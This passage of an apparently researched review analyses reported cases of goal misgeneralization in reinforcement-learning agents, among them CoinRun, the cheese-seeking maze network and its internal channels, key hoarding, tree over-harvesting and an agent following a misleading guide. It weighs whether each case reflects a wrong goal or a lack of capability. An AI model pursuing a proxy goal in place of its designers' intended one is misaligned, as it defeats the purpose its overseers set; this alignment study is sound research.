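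### Does the agent recognize the coin?

Alternatively, the agent may have learned to seek the coin but be unable to recognize it in an unfamiliar place. Langosco and colleagues raise this possibility in their introduction, writing that such an agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere", but they still call the failure goal misgeneralization. On this explanation, however, the agent resembles the robot vacuum cleaner that had the right goal but a mirrored map of the flat.

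Most of the evidence so far also fits this reading. Shah and colleagues found that making a displaced coin invisible had no effect on the agent's score, which is what would happen if the agent couldn't recognize a displaced coin. The passable wall doesn't rule the reading out either. Whenever no coin was in view during training, the coin was further to the right, so an agent that was looking for a coin and saw none would have good reason to keep going right, through a wall if necessary.

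Training also did little to make the network learn what a coin looks like in general. The character always appears in the centre of the screen and the coin was always ahead of it, so coins never appeared in the left half of the image, as Hilton and colleagues point out. Every level also ended with both a coin and a long wall. Their network contained a feature (a pattern of activity in one of its layers) that responded strongly to coins. But the network once mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin when the shape was next to a wall, and for a single step the critic's estimate of success rose from 95% to 98%.

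This weakens the most striking example of the failure, in which the agent jumps against the wall with the coin behind it. The coin is in the half of the screen where none appeared during training, so the agent's failure to turn around may be better evidence of what it can recognize than of what it is trying to do.

jbkjr and Langosco looked into this in 2021. They first ran the published network from *Understanding RL Vision* on levels with randomly placed coins, and it ignored the coin just as their own agent did. Next they repeated the feature analysis on images from those levels. On ordinary levels, one feature clearly picked out coins. On the altered levels, several features responded to images with coins in them, some of which also contained saws or coloured ground, and none seemed to pick out the coin regardless of its surroundings. The coin also generally no longer raised the critic's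 estimate. They called the feature results somewhat inconclusive, since the network still seemed sensitive to the coin in some way.

Jacob Hilton, the main contributor to *Understanding RL Vision*, identified the gap in this analysis in a comment on the post. The coin could have lost its influence because the early part of the network responded to it less, or because the later part gave that response less weight. Only a weaker early response would be a failure of recognition. He suspected both. He also pointed out that the network had learned on the original version of CoinRun, while the altered levels came from the later version, which looks slightly different, so the coin's position was not the only change. Even so, Hilton had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level.

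In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand over single moves to an expert agent that had trained on levels with randomly placed coins. In one set of tests, the agent handed over whenever it was unusually uncertain which move to choose. It did this most often at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of a level. Finding the coin in an unexpected place evidently did little to make it less certain of its moves.

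Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers on the altered levels to decide when the expert should take over. One took the screen as input and called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other took only the activity in the agent's second-to-last layer as input. It called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Training would have rewarded this controller for using information about the coin, so Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

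The inference is reasonable for the layer they examined, but that layer comes just before the network's decision, by which point the network may have discarded anything that doesn't affect its next move. Hilton and colleagues found their coin feature much earlier, in the third of five image-processing layers. The agent could therefore detect the coin and then drop the information, as one would expect if its goal were to move right, or it could fail to detect the coin at all. The results from the second-to-last layer are consistent with both explanations.

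A better experiment would keep the coin in familiar surroundings and change only how much the agent gains by going there. For example, a researcher could place a coin in the right half of the screen beside a long wall, as in training, but add a path over the wall that leads further right. If the agent took the path while the coin feature was as active as usual, poor recognition of the coin would be an unlikely explanation.

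Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, the label is the same whether or not the agent can recognize coins in new places. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, an agent that can't recognize them there still counts as capable of collecting them if it can learn to do so quickly, so the label depends on how much training it would need.

### Could the agent soon learn to get the coin?

The experiments with random coins seem to answer this. Besides the result for 2% of levels, Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to collect them anywhere in the level. A little variety in training was enough for agents to collect coins in new places.

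However, these agents trained with coins in varied positions from the start. The results show that such networks can learn the intended task with only a modest change to the levels. They don't show how quickly an agent that has already learned to run right could switch to the intended task, and the definition depends on that speed. An agent might learn about coins easily at the start of training but find it hard to unlearn a habit that has earned it full reward for 200 million steps.

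Armstrong and colleagues' adapted agent comes closer to the right experiment. Their method is called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). The agent first trained with rewards on ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins and no reward information, mostly by going right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each. The algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one amounting to "go right" and the other to "get the coin". A person could then look at one typical image for each candidate and pick the correct one.

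After a human selected "get the coin", the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on altered levels, using its own estimate of the reward. It then collected the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 test levels, 12.57 percentage points more than the standard agent. A "prudent" version, which received no human choice and pursued the average of the two candidates, reached 65.42%. In the level where the standard agent kept jumping at the wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin, which it had never needed to do in ordinary levels.

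The additional training lasted 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million for the standard agent. Armstrong and colleagues did not test how much a new network would learn in that time, but it would presumably be very little. If so, the adapted agent was using skills it already had, such as jumping and dodging, and only needed to direct them towards the coin.

Several facts limit what this result shows. The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, so it had not learned to perform the intended task well, which the definition requires. It also received two successive images, while Langosco and colleagues' agent received one. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect how it arrived at the two candidates. Because ACE works out the reward separately, its success doesn't show that the original agent could already recognize a coin in a new place. The agent may have learned this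 during the additional 100,000 steps.

### CoinRun and the five conditions

*Correct feedback* is the easiest condition to confirm, because the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still uses CoinRun as its example of goal misgeneralization for this reason. Running past the coin earns nothing, so the agent is not exploiting a badly written reward.

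*Training success* is also in little doubt. Langosco and colleagues report that their agent reliably reached the coin on ordinary levels. Hilton and colleagues' agents had a 99% success rate on new levels, so memorization alone is unlikely to explain the success.

The evidence for *retained skill* is good but incomplete. The agent visibly keeps dodging obstacles after the coin is moved, and the obstacles are no harder than before, so it very probably kept its skill. A published count of deaths and stuck runs on the altered levels would measure this directly.

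CoinRun also meets the *attributable goal* condition, in the behavioural sense that both 2022 definitions use. "Move right while staying alive" describes a task that takes skill, and it correctly predicts what happens at a passable wall. The agent may still be looking for a coin it can't recognize. That would change the explanation of the failure and probably the best repair, but the description of the agent's behaviour would still hold.

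*Available competence* is likely but unproven. Shah and colleagues list CoinRun among their examples of goal misgeneralization, but their replication varies the original training and does not test quick tuning. The ACE result gives some support, though it falls short of good performance. The direct test is to retrain the standard agent with randomly placed coins and compare it with a new network. This would take little compute, since the original training took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. On the present evidence, the case meets Langosco and colleagues' definition, but it meets Shah and colleagues' only if we assume that the agent would pass this test.

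## Behaviour and internal signals of maze agents

Langosco and colleagues ran a similar experiment in a maze. A mouse starts in the bottom left corner and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which ends the run. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers placed the cheese randomly in new mazes, the mouse ignored it and went to the top right corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who later rebuilt this maze for a training study, credit the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger with the idea.

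The maze has two advantages over CoinRun for studying why an agent fails. Every image shows the whole maze, so the cheese is always on screen. Researchers can also change a single wall, or move the cheese by one square, and compare the network's activity before and after. Several people have done this, and their results are harder to fit to the definitions than the original report suggests.

### Cheese in the corner and cheese near the corner

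*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes fifteen maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. All are networks with the same design and about 3.5 million parameters, and each trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps. They differ in where the cheese was placed during training. For the first network it was always in the top right corner, for the second it was somewhere in the top right 2 by 2 squares, and so on up to 15 by 15.

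The mouse reported to ignore the cheese was a network trained with the cheese exactly in the corner. Later researchers studied the internals of a different network, trained with the cheese placed within a 5 by 5 region. Langosco and colleagues found that networks trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised them, because location no longer matches the reward perfectly when the region is larger.

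"Go to the corner" is a proxy goal for the corner network because it earned full reward in every training run. It did not earn nearly as much for the 5 by 5 network. In a full-sized maze, the 5 by 5 region always has at least nine open squares, so the cheese lay exactly in the corner in at most one run out of nine. In the other runs, a mouse that walked to the corner and stayed there would have found the cheese only if it lay on the way. A rule that fits the 5 by 5 network's training rewards better is "go to the top right region, then find the cheese".

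Turner (2023) reports in *Maze-solving agents* that the corner network never goes out of its way for cheese and the 2 by 2 network rarely does. The networks trained with larger regions all go out of their way for it.

### What predicts the mouse's choice

To study the 5 by 5 network's choices, Mini and colleagues used mazes where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split. The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares. The mouse has to choose at the square where the two paths split, which they call the decision square. They sampled 10,000 mazes, removed those without a decision square and those with cheese in the training region, and kept 5,239 runs.

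The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so this network usually does what its designers wanted even when the cheese is outside the training region and off the route to the corner.

Mini and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome of each run from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of the three was larger. A statistical model using all three correctly predicted 82.4% of runs not used to fit it, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the mouse reaches the cheese, which is a little over a third fewer errors.

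Most of the improvement comes from the distance between the cheese and the corner. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9%, whereas dropping either of the others lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. In a forum post with the same title as the later paper, Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) describe one maze where the mouse makes a four-square detour for the cheese and another, with the cheese further from the corner, where it doesn't make a two-square detour.

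If the mouse planned its route well, its choice would depend only on the number of steps to the cheese, since it can't walk through walls. Because the straight-line distance from the decision square also had an effect, Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit of it. In their appendix they are rightly more cautious about this distance than about the number of steps, because in several of the other networks it had no effect or a slightly positive one.

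In some mazes the mouse reaches neither the cheese nor the corner, and Turner shows cases where it heads for the top right but settles in a dead end short of the corner. The statistical model counts these runs, like those that end in the corner, as "does not reach the cheese". Getting stuck seems to be rare, but as with CoinRun, a separate count of such runs would help.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

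An image-processing network turns a picture into many grids of numbers, called channels, each laid out roughly like the picture. The numbers are activations, and a high one means the channel has responded to something at that place. A layer about halfway through the 5 by 5 network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found eleven whose high activations are located where the cheese is and move when it moves.

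They tested this by resampling. While the network processed one maze, they overwrote the eleven channels with their values from a second maze, then let the network finish its calculation. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, values from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing, however different its walls are. Values from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese were there.

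Across 200 mazes, replacing the eleven channels' values with those from a maze with cheese elsewhere changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases. Using values from a maze with cheese in the same place changed it in 11%. The channels evidently carry the cheese's position, plus some other information that affects the mouse's moves.

A broader measure gave a weaker result. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, move probabilities changed by 1.26% with the cheese elsewhere and 0.88% with the cheese in the same place. For eleven channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues say that one of them had expected a larger contrast. They point out that the average includes many squares where the mouse has no real choice, which dilutes large changes at the few squares that matter.

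In one test, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55, one of the eleven channels, to a high value at a location they chose. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best for locations near the route from the bottom left to the top right. In some mazes the mouse ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores cheese.

In 13 by 13 mazes, the typical probability of a correct move at each step towards the chosen square averaged 0.647 with channel 55 edited and 0.695 with all eleven channels edited. These are per-step probabilities, so at 0.647 a mouse would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time. Placing real cheese on the square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

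### Motivation or belief

In the forum post, the researchers described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". A commenter asked why they didn't take it to encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. The commenter argued that when someone moves the cheese, the agent's model of its location is what should obviously change.

Two of the researchers replied. One said that the different channels that track the cheese do more than record its position, because each seems to start a computation that favours pursuing the cheese under slightly different conditions. The other said that changing the mouse's belief about where the cheese is counts as one way of changing its motivation. On this view, a motivation is whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a location that changes with the cheese's position, and it will always break down into steps that don't look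 like motivation. The commenter accepted that motivation must consist of simpler parts but doubted that editing beliefs would let anyone control a much more capable agent, and the researcher agreed.

Another experiment favours the commenter's reading. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by recording the network's activations at the starting square with cheese in the maze and subtracting those recorded without it. When they subtracted this vector at every later step, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved exactly as if the cheese were hidden. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese lay within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector did not make the mouse keener on cheese. The vector behaves more like information that there is cheese at a particular spot than like a desire for cheese, which one would expect to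 work wherever the cheese was and to have some effect when added.

The belief reading is more useful for distinguishing goals from capabilities. In CoinRun, the agent may have failed to recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place, but the maze network does register cheese far from the corner, at least midway through its computation. In one of Mini and colleagues' examples, the mouse went to the resampled position when it was near the corner and ignored it when it was far away. The cause of the mouse passing up distant cheese therefore seems to arise after the network has located it. There are few examples, though, and a better test would compare the eleven channels in mazes where the mouse takes the cheese with those where it walks past.

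### A channel that pushes the mouse up

In 2023 another researcher looked for the failure in the last image-processing layer of the same network. He started with two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. Channel 121 responded very differently to the two mazes, with high total activation when the path to the cheese led up and low activation otherwise.

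In mazes like those in training, when the channel was highly active at a decision square, the cheese almost always lay upward and the mouse went up. When the cheese was outside the 5 by 5 region and the channel was highly active, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time, but this usually took it away from the cheese. Channel 73 showed the same pattern for moves to the right. When it was highly active, the mouse went right 98% of the time in both kinds of maze, but the cheese was to the right in 98% of the training-like mazes and only 33% of the others.

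To test whether channel 121 causes the upward moves, the researcher set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. He used 15 by 15 mazes because the mouse hardly ever found cheese in that corner of the largest ones. The mouse found the cheese in about 40% of the mazes with the original network and in 52% with the altered one. Zeroing the channel helped in 15.7% of the mazes and hurt in 3.5%.

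This is good evidence that the channel drives upward moves, but weaker evidence about the origin of the failure. The mouse starts in the bottom left corner and seldom needs to go up to reach cheese in the bottom right, so almost any change that made it go up less often should help. If the cheese were in the top left corner, the same change would presumably hurt. The altered mouse still missed the cheese in nearly half the mazes, so other parts of the network must also contribute to the failure.

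### Wrong goal, several goals or wrong directions

The simplest explanation, that the mouse has learned the wrong goal of reaching the top right corner, fits the network trained with cheese exactly there but not the 5 by 5 network. In most mazes that force a choice between the corner and the cheese, the 5 by 5 network leaves the route to the corner and heads for the cheese.

Mini and colleagues conclude instead that the 5 by 5 network has several goals and that features of the maze determine which one it pursues. They point out that the choice isn't random, since distances predict it. Turner found further support in a second vector, calculated from a maze with an open path to the extreme top right and the same maze without one. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner, even in mazes where the mouse would normally stop short. Subtracting the cheese vector at the same time made the mouse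 ignore the cheese as well, so the pulls toward the corner and the cheese seem partly separate. However, subtracting the top right vector did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner, and Turner could not explain why.

A mouse can make predictable choices without having several goals. If its only goal were to find cheese, it would show the same pattern if it became worse at using what it sees the farther the cheese was from the training region. The distance from the cheese to the corner would then best predict its choices, as it actually does. Such a mouse might head for the usual place, like a CoinRun agent that fails to recognize the coin.

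The results for channels 121 and 73 suggest a third reading, in which the network's internal signals point the agent in the wrong direction. Late in the network's calculation, some channels push the agent "up" or "right". These pushes led to the cheese in training, but in other mazes they often lead to the corner. The researcher who found these channels suspected that the network adds up many such pushes and fails because some of them don't carry over to new mazes. If a channel's function is to work out the way to the cheese, its error resembles the robot vacuum cleaner's mirrored map and could be called a lack of capability, but if its function is to find the way to the corner, it is working correctly.

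The tables of moves can't be used to tell which of these descriptions is right. A decision square usually has only two ways forward, one to the cheese and one to the corner, so a signal that wrongly points away from the cheese will nearly always point to the corner. Squares on side branches would be more informative, because a wrong turn there need not lead to the corner. If the errors still pointed to the corner, a pull towards it would be the better explanation.

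Under the two 2022 definitions, the corner network has an obvious *attributable goal* and clearly retains its skill at mazes. But it has never needed to detect the cheese, so its *available competence* is open to doubt until someone retrains it briefly with the cheese in other places. The 5 by 5 network plainly has the competence, since it reaches distant cheese without retraining, but its goal is harder to name. The definition of Langosco and colleagues also requires "low" reward outside the training region, without setting a threshold, and this network's reward there is lower than in training but not obviously low.

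### The yellow gem and the red line

In their second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random place in the maze. They then put it in mazes with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent sometimes got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it usually went for the gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 runs, leaving out those where it had to cross the red line to get there.

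*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) examines what the agent could see. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 mazes, this made the line vanish from about half of the mazes and the gem from about 20%. When visible, either object took up between one and four pixels.

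This makes the 89% figure weaker evidence of a preference for the gem. An agent with no preference might go to whichever object it can see and pick at random when it can see both or neither. If the two objects vanish independently, that agent would choose the gem 65% of the time. An agent that always prefers a visible gem would choose it 85% of the time, close to the reported figure. So the agent probably did prefer the gem, but a large part of the gap between 50% and 89% may be due to lines it couldn't see.

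The tiny images also make the agent's competence uncertain. A line and a gem of one to four pixels hardly differ in shape, so if the designers wanted the agent to collect lines of any colour, it may not have had enough information to learn to do so, however much it was tuned.

### A thousand agents and three colour channels

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version of the maze to remove these problems. It was always 5 by 5 and had no dead ends. They redrew the objects in pure colours and kept their shapes visible. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million runs. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a network's initial values and its training mazes.

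The experiments measured capability and preference separately. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object and a random agent 96, so long runs indicated lost capability. Preference was measured by how often the agent reached each object first. An agent heading for one object accidentally stepped on an invisible second object first about 20% of the time, so reaching one object first in 80% of runs counted as a full preference.

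Of the first 100 agents, all trained on a yellow line, most kept their skill and strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. A few were just as skilful but had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost their skill.

They propose that the agent's apparent preference for yellow comes from how image files store colour. Each pixel is stored as three numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow has high values for both red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line by its red value, its green value or both, and training doesn't favour any of these. An agent that relies on green can't easily detect a red line, but the yellow gem still has a high green value. The apparent preference would then depend on which value the agent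 happened to use.

In tests on black backgrounds, about as many agents preferred the red line as the green line, though many had no strong preference. An agent's preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line, which is substantial, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a stronger relationship.

Some of their results do not fit. A green line and a yellow gem have the same green value, so an agent that relies on that value should have no reason to prefer the line unless it also responds to shape. In another experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red value could help them. The researchers expected no misgeneralization, but when they offered the agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half chose each one, which the researchers could not explain. Of 512 agents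 trained on a white line, exactly one combined high skill with a strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line.

### Whether there was an intended goal

Langosco and colleagues call the case goal misgeneralization if the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems". Ramanauskas and Şimşek likewise say that goal misgeneralization occurred if the designer intended the goal to be a line.

The condition matters because nothing in the training settles it. The agent earned its reward for reaching a yellow line, and the test mazes contain none. A designer who wanted lines would see a failure, one who wanted yellow things would see a success, and one who wanted only yellow lines would have no reason to care which object the agent chose. All three could have used the same reward code, mazes and trained network. The cheese maze, by contrast, still contains cheese after the move, so the original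 reward still applies.

Every case of goal misgeneralization depends on what the designers intended, and training doesn't determine which of several matching goals they had in mind. For CoinRun and the cheese maze, the reward code records that intention and gives a definite score to whatever the agent does in the test. Here, the designers would first have to extend the code to cover red lines and yellow gems. Until they do, "low reward" and "inconsistent with the intended goal" have no definite meaning, and the case can't satisfy either of the 2022 definitions.

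The experiment does show that an agent can have definite preferences about objects that its training never covered. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this on a larger scale. They asked how goals generalize, whether or not the result is wanted, which mostly avoided the question of intention. They trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, and trained some of these agents on two different objects in turn. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs for each pair.

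To test whether the choices were coherent, the researchers gave each object a single score for each agent, fitted to three quarters of the pairs. They then used the scores to predict which object the agent would pick more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. Such scores therefore describe an agent's goal quite well, even though its training did not cover most of the choices.

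In Brown and Young's mazes, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour, the reverse of the 2022 result. Image size may be part of the reason. They used 128 by 128 pixels for an 8 by 8 maze, so each square was about 16 pixels across, compared with two or three in the original experiment. Agents that first learned to reach one object also kept some of their preference for its colour or shape after learning to reach another, so two agents with the same final task could choose differently between the same two objects.

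## Agents that over-collect, over-harvest or follow a bad guide

The choice between a yellow gem and a red line is hard to judge because the original reward covers neither object. In four other cases, the original reward still applies after the distribution shift, so the intended goal is clear. Langosco and colleagues describe an agent that hoards keys. Shah and colleagues describe three more agents, which hoard shields, cut down every tree, and follow a guide to the wrong places. All four agents clearly keep some skills, but each case leaves at least one of the five conditions in doubt. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later rebuilt the key task and two cheese mazes, and scored their agents on both the proxy goal and the intended one.

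### Surplus keys and pictures of keys

In Keys and Chests, an environment Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019, an agent collects keys in a maze and uses them to open chests. Each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless.

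The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, and it earned much less reward than in training. The researchers describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that one reason is that keys are a denser target than rewards, since the agent has to pick up a key for every chest it opens.

Fetching surplus keys only delays the agent, and training penalized delay very lightly. A reward lost 0.1% of its value with each step the agent took to reach it, so a 50-step detour reduced the reward for the next chest by about 5%. A much lower reward therefore suggests that the agent left some chests unopened. The comparison with training is rough, however, because it holds only if the agent could open the same number of chests in both sets of mazes. That number is the number of keys or the number of chests,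 whichever is smaller.

One reason the agent left chests unopened has little to do with goals. The game shows the keys the agent is carrying as small pictures in the top right corner of the screen. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the run trying to reach these pictures instead of opening the remaining chests.

This looks like a perceptual error, in which the agent mistakes a picture of a key for a key in the maze. It gains neither chests nor keys in such a run, so it isn't close to optimal for any goal anyone has named. The distribution shift may have caused the error. Keys were scarce in training and the agent could soon spend them, so it would seldom have seen a row of key pictures in the corner. But an agent that wasn't seeking keys would have no reason to chase pictures of them, so the same run can be evidence of both an unintended goal and a capability failure.

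Langosco and colleagues say only that these runs happen occasionally. A separate count would show how much of the lost reward comes from hoarding and how much from the pictures. Apart from these runs, the evidence that the agent was capable of the intended behaviour is fairly strong. It opened chests throughout its training, and the intended behaviour in the test mazes is the same sequence of taking a key and going to a chest.

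### Shields after the monsters have gone

Monster Gridworld is a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 point each time a monster catches it without a shield. If it is carrying a shield, it loses no points, and the monster and the shield both disappear. The monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn, so it can't rely on outrunning them. The best strategy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

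Shah and colleagues trained agents on runs of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on runs of 200. The grid almost always has monsters during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on 25-step runs rarely sees a grid without them. In a longer run, the agent often destroys all the monsters, so it causes the distribution shift itself by continuing to play.

In the test, the agents with 25-step training collected more shields and fewer apples than those with 200-step training. The agents with 100-step training behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents. Once the monsters had gone, the 100-step and 200-step agents picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent that moves at random.

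Most of the conditions hold. The reward code gives no reward for a shield, and the agents still collect things efficiently. They also have all or most of the competence the intended goal needs, since they already collect some apples.

The attributable goal is harder to establish. The 25-step training fits a range of goals, from preferring shields only while there are monsters, as intended, to always preferring them. Shah and colleagues place the agents' behaviour in the middle of this range. But they also require an agent to score near-optimally on some non-trivial task, and an agent in the middle does not do so for the goal at either end of the range. It collects fewer shields than an agent that always prefers them, and fewer apples than one that does what the designers wanted.

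The paper's summary of the case names a different goal, "collect apples and shields", which the agents might pursue well. A researcher could test this by training another agent with a point for every apple and every shield, then comparing its total with the original agents' totals. Without that comparison, the phrase may only describe what the agents picked up.

The average may also hide clearer behaviour in individual agents. The researchers trained ten agents for each length, dropped the best and the worst, and averaged the remaining eight over 100 runs each. If some of the eight always preferred shields and others behaved as intended, the average would fall in the middle even though each agent had a definite goal. Scores for the individual agents would show whether this happened.

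The agents could also have collected too many shields without having an unintended goal. A grid without monsters was unfamiliar to them, and they may not have reliably detected that the danger was over. An agent whose goal was to collect apples would do the same if it sometimes acted as if there were still monsters.

### Felling the last tree

The agent in Tree Gridworld earns 1 point for each tree it chops on a 10 by 10 grid that starts with ten trees. New trees appear at random, and more often when more trees are standing. If n trees are left, and n is less than ten, the chance of a new one at each step is

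r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

| Trees left | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 11.5 |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |

An agent that spares the last tree can expect another within about a dozen steps, whereas one that chops it waits a million steps on average. Even if the agent is rewarded only for chopping, chopping sustainably therefore earns more reward over any reasonable length of time, so the feedback counts as correct.

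The agent learns continually on 256 copies of the grid, which are never reset. There is no separate test, so Shah and colleagues treat all the agent's experience up to a given moment as training and whatever follows as the new situation. At first the agent moves at random and rarely chops, so most grids stay full of trees. As it improves, its reward rises and the trees thin out. It keeps chopping even when only one to three trees are left, and most grids lose all their trees. The reward then stays near zero for a long time.

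Eventually the agent learns to leave the last few trees alone, and the trees recover. By the end it rarely chops until at least seven are standing. In other experiments, where the minimum chance of a new tree was zero, the trees never came back.

They label the moment just before the collapse as goal misgeneralization. Up to then, chopping faster had always earned more, so the agent's experience fitted both sustainable felling and felling as fast as possible. To measure how keenly it chopped, they calculated its affinity for trees:

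affinity = (agent's reward − random agent's reward) / (greedy agent's reward − random agent's reward)

The greedy agent always goes for trees. An affinity of 0 corresponds roughly to random movement, and an affinity of 1 to chopping as fast as possible. The researchers measured affinity on grids where trees grow back immediately, to keep their number fixed. Around the collapse, the agent's affinity with one to three trees left was "non-trivial", which shows that it wasn't felling them by accident. A near-optimal score for chopping as fast as possible would be an affinity close to 1, which the researchers don't claim.

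This case is hard to classify as goal misgeneralization mainly because the agent may not have been able to fell trees sustainably, since it cut them down before it had ever practised doing so. The trees had survived until then because the agent was bad at chopping, not because it held back. Someone could reasonably call the collapse a capability failure, an ordinary stage of learning in which the agent had mastered half of the task.

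On the other hand, holding back requires no new movements. The agent sees the whole grid and only has to stop chopping when few trees are left. A network that can already find and fell trees might learn this very quickly.

The agent's slow recovery doesn't show which view is right, because the agent had almost nothing to learn from. A new tree appears on a bare grid about once in a million steps, so even 256 bare grids would together produce only one about every 3,900 steps. A fair test would be to copy the agent just before the collapse, put the copy on fresh grids, and compare how soon it and an untrained network learn to cut trees sustainably.

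The agent was also less successful in training here than agents were in CoinRun or the mazes. It earned its best reward before the collapse by using up the trees, and it had never done well sustainably.

### The guide that goes the wrong way

The Cultural General Intelligence Team built the remaining agent to study imitation, not to show goal misgeneralization. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the team trained agents to learn from others in real time. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world with hills and obstacles, and has to visit coloured spheres in a repeating order that it isn't told. It earns 1 point for each correct sphere and loses 1 for each wrong one. The first sphere always counts as correct.

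Going round the correct cycle in either direction earns points, so with n spheres a random guess at the order is right with probability 2/(n − 1)!, or 1 in 3 for four spheres and 1 in 12 for five. In training, a scripted guide that followed the correct order was often present and sometimes vanished partway through. The agent learned to follow the guide and to repeat the route after the guide vanished.

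Shah and colleagues replaced this guide with an "anti-expert", which always goes to a wrong sphere next. They ran 100 tests with each type of guide, in worlds of 32 by 32 metres with five spheres. The agent followed the anti-expert and scored far worse than a random policy, even though its inputs included its past reward, which showed that it was losing points.

For comparison, the researchers also produced a capability failure in the same agent by vertically flipping its input, which comes from a 14 by 14 grid of rays that detect what they hit and how far away it is. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

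An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with a score of 0 or 1, while one that follows the anti-expert keeps losing points. Goal misgeneralization therefore leaves the agent with a lower score here than a capability failure would.

As a control, though, the flipped picture has the same limit as the contrast change in CoinRun. It distorts everything the agent senses, whereas the anti-expert leaves the surroundings familiar and changes only the route and the rewards. The control shows how this agent behaves without its skills, but not whether it had the particular skills that the intended goal required.

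Of the four cases, this one has the best evidence for an attributable goal. The Cultural General Intelligence Team used tasks that each have two equally good directions, and the guide shows one of them. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the direction it had been shown. In another test, the guide showed a wrong route and then vanished, and the agent kept following that route alone. "Repeat the route you were shown" therefore predicts more of the agent's behaviour than "stay close to your partner", which would give it nothing to do once the guide had gone.

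The reward was never for following the guide, so the feedback was correct. But training also included a separate objective, predicting the guide's position, which pushed the network to attend to the guide without favouring any particular route.

### Could the agent find the order alone?

An agent with a bad guide is meant to notice the penalties, stop following the guide and work out the correct order by trial and error. Shah and colleagues list the agent's capabilities as moving through the environment and imitating another agent, neither of which includes working out an order.

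The original experiments suggest that the agent could not do it. The Cultural General Intelligence Team report that the agent "cannot solve the task" when there is no guide in the world. Their measure of how much an agent depends on its guide points the same way:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

Here E is the guide's score, and the three A terms are the agent's scores with the guide present throughout, absent throughout, and present for the first half only. During training this measure stayed between about 0.75 and 0.85. If the agent doesn't outscore its guide, a value of 0.75 means it earns at most 25% of the guide's score when alone, and 0.85 means at most 15%.

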